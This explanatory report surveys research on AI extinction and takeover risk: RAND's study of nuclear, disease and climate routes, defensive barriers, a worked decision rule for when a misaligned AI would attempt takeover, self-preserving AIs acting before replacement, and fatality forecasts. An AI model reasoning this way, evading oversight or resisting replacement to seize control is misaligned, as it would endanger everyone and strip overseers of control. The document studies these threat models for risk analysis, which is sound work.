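The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of society or the death of nearly everyone as extinction.

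They examined three routes: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and cold. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the warheads to hit everyone directly. The smoke would block less sunlight than the dust from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't contaminate all the world's farmland.

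The RAND team was more worried about disease. Vermeer notes that a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger, because it would have to find and kill those people by other means. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

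They found that ordinary warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their own hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need, whichever route it took:

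- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without humans, since it would have to continue after society had collapsed.

The team believes that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

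AI Impacts raised the constraint that an AI would need to be able to operate without people before it killed everyone. An AI could therefore kill most people in a year and still have to wait until its factories could sustain it without human help before killing the rest.

The time people would have to respond varies greatly by route. A nuclear exchange could be over within hours, leaving no time to prevent it, but the hunger that followed would last for years, giving survivors time to adapt. A pandemic would give distant communities weeks or months to close themselves off. The climate route should give the most warning, because somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale and the planet would then take time to heat up. In a comparable case, chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, but countries did not agree to restrict them until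 1987. Delay would be especially harmful with heat-trapping gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years.

Some of RAND's reassurance also applied only to the present. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes the study as saying that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of strict safeguards in the systems that control them. That could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions, or if an AI broke into those systems or deceived the officials in charge.

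### Objections to the study

RAND tested each route separately, but an AI could use several at once. The study admits this, and adds that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, including natural ones. How much combining them would help depends on whether the same people survive each time. Suppose that three disasters each spare 1% of the people alive when they strike. If survival is a matter of chance, the number left is

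$$8.3 \text{ billion} \times 0.01^3 = 8{,}300$$

which is close to the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could rebuild the species. But if the same remote 1% escape all three, 83 million people are left. The truth probably lies in between. Living on a distant island would help against both war and disease, but it would be no protection against a hotter planet.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, objects to RAND's whole method. It argues that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three routes that people already know about, and that RAND's three researchers were in effect trying to guess the plans of something much smarter than they are.

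This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible. Three people's failure to find a method is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too, and RAND's team came close to finding one. But it doesn't follow that a method exists. Some of the obstacles RAND found are physical, such as the distance between settlements, and an AI would have to deal with those however clever it was.

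The Observatory's other argument is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million or so inhabitants. Once an AI controlled humanity, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The Rotterdam figure is too low to be a general guide. Germany had invaded four days before the raid, many other people had died in the fighting, and an army was there to occupy the country. An AI that threatened cities without having soldiers, police or collaborators would find it harder to turn a surrender into lasting control. The broader argument is still sound, and it doesn't contradict RAND's findings. RAND studied how an AI could kill everyone, whereas the Observatory is asking how it could rule them, which might take far fewer deaths and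 far less time.

Vermeer also says that none of the study's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of those three, but a fast-growing robot economy could do similar damage as a side effect. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight after

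$$\log_2 \frac{12{,}000}{20} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which would warm the planet by at least 6°C. Two more doublings would take the warming past 20°C. This applies mainly to nuclear power, because solar panels mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway and so add much less heat. An AI that was merely indifferent to people could cause this warming. But people would have most of a decade to notice the growth and stop it, if they still had the power to do so.

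Other researchers disagree with RAND about nuclear war. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* examined 17 global threats and concluded that nuclear war and malicious use of AI could each end humanity this century. The likelihood of both "remains low", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The AI threat in the study is people using AI to do harm, so the study is little evidence of how fast a misaligned AI could act alone.

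### Where people could break the chain

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a misaligned AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if a series of barriers fails. Developers fail to align the AI, and their tests miss the problem. Containment then fails to restrict what the AI can reach, and governance fails to prevent a dangerous use of it. Once harm begins, people fail to interrupt it and then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Stopping any essential step blocks that path, though the AI might have others.

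The historical cases suggest that which defenses work depends on how quickly harm spreads and whether someone can stop it at its source. Only prevention could have protected computers from the Slammer worm, because it finished spreading before anyone could react. CrowdStrike's engineers acted quickly enough to limit the damage from its faulty update because the company controlled the source and could withdraw the update. A misaligned AI might prevent its developer from withdrawing it. COVID-19 spread slowly enough for governments to close borders and scientists to develop vaccines before half of humanity had caught it.

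The later barriers matter more for extinction than for lesser disasters. Once a harm has reached half of humanity, intervention has largely failed, but islands can still close their ports and communities can still store food and seed. These measures could prevent extinction even if billions of people died. They might do nothing against disempowerment, since an AI could still rule an island that has plenty of food.

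People can't respond until they know what they are facing. In a crisis exercise designed by RAND, players advise the US president during a major cyberattack and learn only about a week later that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. If the number of people affected doubled every five days, it would grow by a factor of 2.6 in a week. A response delayed by a week would do nothing to slow the spread of anything as fast as Slammer.

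Governments aren't well prepared to recognise such a case early. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for analysing these incidents and experts don't agree on the best warning signs. Detection relies heavily on AI companies testing and monitoring their own models, which may behave differently when tested.

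Counting barriers can also make people seem safer than they are. If two barriers each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail 1% of the time. If both depended on the same power grid or the same few officials, they could fail together almost 10% of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the institutions that prevent a catastrophe would often also have to lead the recovery.

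Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent heat-trapping chemicals and better surveillance for new diseases. Each would make one of RAND's three routes harder for an AI to use, and would be worth having even without that threat because it also protects against harm from other causes.

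## When a misaligned AI would act, and what share of people would die

An AI that could seize power would still have to choose when to try. Waiting would delay the harm and could change how many people died.

### What an AI gains and risks by waiting

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives 30 months before most people die. On AXRP in August 2026, Eli Lifland explained that the AI waits so it can finish its self-sufficient base. The biggest risk of waiting is probably that humans decide to take back control, he said, but by then the AI knows this is extremely unlikely. Lifland doesn't feel strongly about the exact number of years, and he concedes it is slightly odd that the AI is almost certain about the humans but still unsure about its own factories.

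Some people argue that a superintelligence would hurry because the expansion of the universe carries a few more galaxies out of its reach every year. Lifland disagrees, because the loss is a very small fraction of what the AI could eventually have.

An AI that people can still retrain or replace has much more to lose by waiting. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI still in training, whose goal might change with further training. Its developers might also abandon it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as another model overtaking it or the board firing the chief executive. Humans might not care whether one meaningless goal replaced another, but it would be a disaster for the AI because nothing would then pursue its current goal.

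*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that a weak AI would know that people were developing more capable AIs, which probably wouldn't share its goals. It might also value success so much that it would try despite poor odds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that a self-preserving AI could have an urgent reason to act if it knew that a new version would replace it, even if it wasn't certain that its plan would work.

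The misaligned AI in *AI 2027* avoids this pressure by making its successor loyal to itself. An AI that couldn't do that might expect to lose whether it waited or not. Lifland said on AXRP that this may be the strongest reason for an AI to leave its company early, even though staying would otherwise give it more computing power and influence.

### A rule for when to act

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let $p_{\text{now}}$ be the chance that a takeover would succeed today, and $p_{\text{later}}$ the chance after a wait. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI loses its opportunity in the meantime, because people replace it or reclaim control, or because a rival acts first. The AI does better by acting now if

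$$p_{\text{now}} > p_{\text{later}} \times (1 - q)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is 0.6 now and 0.95 later. If $q$ is 0.2, waiting gives a chance of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the AI waits. If $q$ is 0.4, waiting gives only 0.57, so it acts now. The AI switches from waiting to acting when $q$ rises above about 0.37.

The length of the wait matters because the risk builds up over time. With the same invented chances of success, the longest wait worth making depends on the monthly risk of losing the opportunity:

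| Monthly risk | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 7.6 years |
| 1% | About 3.8 years |
| 2% | About 23 months |
| 5% | About 9 months |
| 10% | About 4 months |

On these numbers, waiting 30 months makes sense only if the monthly risk is below about 1.5%. A risk that low is plausible for an AI that generals and presidents already trust. An AI in a laboratory that replaces its models every few months couldn't wait long enough for a robot economy to be built.

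An AI has much less reason to wait for the last few percentage points. Raising its chance of success from 95% to 99% justifies a total risk of only about 4%. *Can the AI afford to wait?* observes that some risks, such as a collapse of the company or of the whole AI industry, would be largely beyond the AI's control. These risks are probably smaller than the risk from further training, but they limit how long an AI could wait for near certainty.

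The rule treats a lost opportunity as a total loss, which may be too pessimistic from the AI's point of view. Its successor might share some of its goals. Let $v$ measure how well the AI's goals would do if it lost its own opportunity, with 0 for total failure and 1 for a successful takeover. The AI then acts now if

$$p_{\text{now}} > p_{\text{later}}(1 - q) + qv$$

With $q$ at 0.4 and $v$ at 0.3, the right-hand side rises from 0.57 to 0.69, and the AI waits after all. An AI that expected its goals to survive training mostly intact might therefore choose to wait. Nobody knows how much of a goal would survive, or how much a slightly altered goal would still be worth to the AI.

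### Patience, bargaining and mistakes

How much an AI cares about the distant future affects whether it wants a takeover at all. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward $r$ in each period but runs a fixed risk that humans shut it down. Seizing control costs something once and then removes the risk for good. The AI values each period's reward at a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous period's. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperating forever is worth

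$$\frac{r}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50r$$

while seizing control is worth $99r$ minus the cost. The AI therefore seizes control unless this costs more than about 49 periods' reward. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, cooperating is worth about $9.2r$ and seizing control at most $9r$, so the AI would cooperate even if a takeover were free.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AI in this model gains nothing by waiting and acts either immediately or never. If its chances of success were improving, the patience that makes a takeover attractive would also give it a reason to wait. If a failed attempt lost the AI everything, it would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer a takeover to cooperating forever, even if the takeover involved no other losses.

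Saklakov also argues that peace can't be stable if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first, and the AI will try to act before they do. The argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. If people mistakenly trust the AI, as they do in *AI 2027*, they have no reason to shut it down, so the AI has no reason to rush.

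Some misaligned AIs wouldn't plan far enough ahead to wait for a chance to take over. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, discusses an AI that wants only a high reward in its current training episode. If a takeover won't be possible for six months and the episode ends before then, the AI has no reason to help with it. It might tell humans about another AI's plans if that increased its reward.

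A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that, instead of taking over or waiting, an AI no stronger than the rest of the world could trade with people, ask for legal rights or argue publicly for its goals. Its writings might continue to influence people after they had deleted it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that an AI bent on self-preservation would keep a deal only until it could take over. Even so, a temporary deal would delay a takeover for as long as it lasted.

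All of this assumes that the AI judges well when to act. Another commenter on the forum post expects some AIs to act too early and others to wait too long, because developers may never have selected them for good judgement about their own future. A third replies that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would probably be fairly rational. Even so, if many misaligned AIs exist, the date of the first attempt depends on the most impatient or overconfident one.

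### Early attempts that fail

An early attempt is more likely to fail, and the survivors would then have a warning. They might pause AI development or agree on rules they had long argued about. An AI that waited until it was sure to win would give them no such chance. But a failed attempt could still kill a great many people, and the warning would help only if people recognised what had happened and acted on it before a stronger AI tried.

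Several weak attempts could be dangerous even if each had poor odds. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

In reality, the attempts wouldn't be independent, since people would probably take precautions after the first.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

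Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The first is the takeover itself. Killing people might make an AI more likely to win or to keep power afterwards, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. The second is industrial growth, which could boil the oceans or strip the Earth for materials once the AI was in charge. The third is that the AI might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them.

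| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| An active motive | 8% | 4% | No figure |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. The overall expected share is therefore

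$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

This estimate is an average over very different outcomes, so half of humanity is not necessarily the most likely death toll. It also applies only if a takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover were, hypothetically, 20%, the expected share of people who would die because of one would be about 10%.

Greenblatt's estimate counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years, so the figure would be the same whether everyone died in the first week or after two centuries. His causes do suggest different timings, though. Deaths from the takeover itself would come during the struggle for power or soon after. Deaths from industrial growth would come later, once the growth was large enough to damage the planet.

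His definition of death includes scanning people's brains and running them on computers without their consent, unless they would accept this after thinking about it. He also counts as survival some outcomes that many people would consider worse than dying.

### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. His estimate is more hopeful because he thinks sparing people would delay the AI only slightly. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move people into them and continue expanding. He thinks this would probably delay its growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

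An AI that planned to spread through space for billions of years would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources to such a delay. A billionth of a $50,000 salary is a two-hundredth of a cent. Keeping the Earth habitable would use more, though probably still less than a billionth. Lifland made the same point on AXRP, where he imagined an AI moving everyone to Antarctica while it built elsewhere.

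An AI might give up the few resources needed to keep people alive because it cares about them slightly, as many humans care slightly about animals they never see. It might also do so because someone else would reward it. Greenblatt gives the example of aliens that the AI later meets, and also includes "acausal trade", a kind of bargain between parties that can't communicate but can predict how each other would behave. He thinks this second reason contributes more to human survival than the AI's own kindness does.

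Even if the AI has some reason to spare people, Greenblatt describes three cases in which industrial growth could still kill most of them:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it far more than a billionth of what it wants.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree on limits, so any AI that stopped to build shelters would lose a large share to the others.
- The AI makes a mistake, or never gets round to something it cares about so little.

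A slight preference for human survival also wouldn't prevent many deaths during the takeover. An AI that had already won could build shelters with a tiny share of its resources, but holding back during a fight could make it lose. It would have to care about people a great deal to accept that risk. Slight kindness wouldn't outweigh a strong wish to harm people either.

An AI's impatience helps humans in one way, by making a takeover less attractive. An impatient AI places less value on power it will enjoy only years later, and it has more reason to accept a deal now.

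### The case that indifference would kill everyone

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in people would destroy them. Living things contain energy that it could use. The sun contains far more, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to take only one, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. People could also build a second superintelligence that might threaten the first, and Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter answers that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use a negligible share of the AI's resources.

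In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but that the chance is more like 50% than 99%. He estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks wars between AIs are the most likely cause of extinction, because a lead of a few days could decide who wins.

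Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. But he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace humans with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing them.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a related objection. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends all their money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it, but prefer an extra galaxy much more. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, so the AI would give up the people every time.

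Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of whatever it has. People often behave this way. Even someone who tries to do the most good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His reply shows that such caring is possible, but human behaviour is weak evidence about an AI that developed in a completely different way, and somewhat better evidence about one that learned largely from human writing.

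### Why the toll might be almost nobody or almost everybody

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

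Levin's main argument is that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all. Societies also tend to cope until their defences fail, and then collapse suddenly. For example, a pandemic may become much deadlier once it overwhelms the hospitals. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

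The argument about resistance is better than the one about aircraft because an AI, unlike a crash, can choose how many people to kill. But resistance matters less after the kind of takeover Greenblatt describes, in which people have lost effectively all power. An AI that secure might move people into shelters whether or not they resisted. It might also keep some people alive for a while as allies or workers, which would produce the intermediate death toll Levin considers unlikely.

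Levin doesn't explain how he calculated the 89%, but it matches his other figures if every takeover kills at least 1% of people, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

$$\frac{29 + 0.5 \times 8}{29 + 8} \approx 89\%$$

This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If ten of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the expected toll would fall to about 70%. Much of Levin's disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be about how often an AI could take over without killing many people.

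Levin also doubts that the AI would be rational enough to notice how little it would lose by sparing people. He says that when current AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating or playing a malicious character. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. This worry is reasonable for an AI that resembles today's models, though such an AI might also be more likely to fail in its takeover.

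### The premise that separates the estimates

| Person | What they expect if a misaligned AI takes over |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About half of people die; 25% chance of extinction within 300 years |
| Christiano | Chance of billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99% |
| Lifland | Less than a 50% chance that everyone dies |
| Levin | About 89% of people die |
| Soares | Everyone dies if the AI is indifferent, and it probably would be |

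Lifland gave his figure on AXRP and said many of the people who wrote *AI 2027* had estimates close to 50% at the time, although everyone dies in the ending they thought more likely.

Christiano, Greenblatt and Lifland differ from Soares mainly over whether the AI would have even a very small reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt's own numbers show how much depends on this. Let $c$ be the chance that the AI has such a reason, and $f$ the chance that the reason isn't enough. The chance that industrial growth kills most people is then roughly

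$$1 - c(1 - f)$$

Greenblatt puts $c$ at 85% and $f$ at about 15%, which gives a 28% chance that most people die. He lowers this to 25% because the AI might not want rapid growth. A commenter on his notes would put $c$ no higher than 10–15%. If $c$ is 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, and $f$ is unchanged, the chance rises from 28% to 89%.

Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raises his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people to perhaps 35%, and puts the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. He now gives only a 35% chance that the AI itself cares enough to keep people alive. If trade with aliens or other distant beings had no effect, $c$ would be 35% and the chance that most people die would be about 70%. His relatively hopeful total therefore depends heavily on such trade,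 for which nobody has direct evidence.

Disagreement over $c$ matters less for deaths in the takeover itself, which depend more on the AI's strength and its rivals. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would be less sure of winning without doing so. An AI that hurried because it feared replacement would probably be weak, so it might kill billions of people to win. A patient AI with its own factories could win almost without violence, but it would also be free to kill everyone afterwards.

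## What forecasters and experts predict

The death tolls that Greenblatt, Levin and others expect are individual judgements. Researchers have also asked groups of people for forecasts, usually for the probability that a catastrophe will affect a given share of humanity by a given date. Few of these forecasts estimate how long the harm would take once it started.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were either experts on various risks or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting events a few months or years ahead. They discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them, and could win prizes for writing good explanations.

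A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts of harm caused by AI:

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
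| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times theirs for 2100, so the two groups disagreed partly about timing. A survey after the tournament also suggests this. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction, assuming that AI able to replace all human labour arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so they placed most of the risk at least 30 years after such AI arrived. The 23 experts who answered gave 6% and 7%, so they placed most of it before 2100.

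Doubters in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

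The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

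The review doesn't support the conclusion that the experts are probably right about catastrophe too. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected.

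Superforecasters who took the later survey put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. These answers suggest that accepting they were wrong about the pace of AI might raise their estimates to four or five times the original level, still well below the experts' estimates.

### A disagreement about centuries

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it hadn't persuaded each other. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 sceptics, who thought the risk was small, and 11 concerned participants, who thought it was large, discussed whether by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. At the end, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The organisers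 chose the participants because they disagreed, so these figures don't measure expert opinion in general.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They differed far more over when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

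The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. One sceptic expected powerful AI to arrive later than the concerned group did, and then to take time to become misaligned. After that, the sceptic said, "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans".

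The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what tends to happen when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans got there. Those extinctions are a reasonable precedent for danger, but they often took centuries or longer, so they are a poor guide to speed. The sceptics' position also has a gap, because they thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100 but expected humans to stay in charge for another 350 years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists why they expected this as a question for further research.

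### Two expert panels in 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities, but for much smaller disasters. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

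The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments take no further precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The panel estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce that to 12%.

"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or a harm that can't be priced, such as a lasting global slide into authoritarian rule. An expert who gave 20% might have been imagining any of these. A million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity, and the tournament's threshold is more than 800 times higher. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, because some members nominated themselves and people often rate the dangers in their own field more highly.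 They also warn against treating the 18 risks as independent chances of disaster, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The experts answered separately for two possible worlds:

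| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI that can do everything people do exists by 2030, yet half of the century's risk falls after 2050. If the three medians are read as one person's forecast, they imply a chance of catastrophe of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. In *AI 2027*, most people die about three years after AI takes over coding. The median expert evidently thinks a delay of decades is at least as likely as one that short. This reading is approximate, because the medians may come from three different people.

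Experts who predict a late catastrophe don't necessarily expect the harm to be slow. Two experts could both answer 2070, one imagining 40 peaceful years and then a disease that kills billions in a month, and the other imagining a decline that starts in 2035 but gets bad enough to count as a catastrophe only in 2070.

The two rows are hard to combine into a single forecast because doing so requires the probability of each world. The panel's first report gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone who was 60% sure of slow progress might expect nearly everyone to choose it. The institute has since corrected the report.

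The ninth wave also asked about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. For people who had doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, that is a high figure, and it suggests that many superforecasters doubt the scale of the harm more than its existence. If such an event happens, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives

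$$0.62 \times 0.25 \approx 16\%$$

for an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance than that to a single category of risk, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very worried people can raise, and they include harms that build up gradually and harms without a price. Even so, the two panels seem to disagree.

### What Metaculus users expect

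The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the world's population of at least 10% within five years. In one question, users forecast whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The 95% fall may take up to 25 years, so the question allows for slow harm after a fast start.

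The combined forecast on Metaculus was 45% in late 2024, when individual answers were spread widely between about 13% and 86%. It had dropped to 22% by August 2025 and was 30% in June 2026, with 329 forecasters. Nothing that happened in those months tells us much about how many people would survive an AI catastrophe, so the swings probably reflect who was answering and how they felt about AI. At 30%, the forecasters think even a disaster on this scale would more likely than not leave over 415 million people alive.

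An overall forecast can depend heavily on how a site combines individual answers. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters. Their median was 1%, but their mean was 19.1% because a minority thought it very likely.

Answers to related questions can also be hard to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 with a 12% chance, implied by other Metaculus questions, that the population falls by more than 95%. Both could be right only if about 39 in 40 such collapses left survivors. A more likely explanation for the gap is that different people answered the questions.

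Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300, when* (2022) comes closer to asking how long the harm would take. It asks when the last human would die. In January 2025, the median of 66 forecasters was March 2046, and the middle half of the forecast ran from late 2032 to early 2101. The forecast doesn't give a duration because it doesn't include when the harm would begin. If the last death came in 2046, the harm would have taken one year if the first deaths came in 2045, or sixteen years if they came in 2030.

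### Estimating from precedent

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) takes this approach to AI more capable than humans. It uses past examples from categories that such AI might belong to, including species that became much more intelligent than their neighbours, alleged extinction threats such as asteroids, major inventions, and products with serious defects.

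Estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which precedents one trusts and how one combines them. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%. Based on these precedents, AI is much more likely to end up controlling a large share of humanity's resources than to cause human extinction. Humans, for example, took over much of the land that other species used but left most of those species alive.

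The weaknesses are easiest to see in the case of inventions. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on the starting assumption and on how many inventions one counts. With the standard assumption that Freitas-Groff uses, the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction, after $n$ that did not, is

$$\frac{0.5}{n + 1}$$

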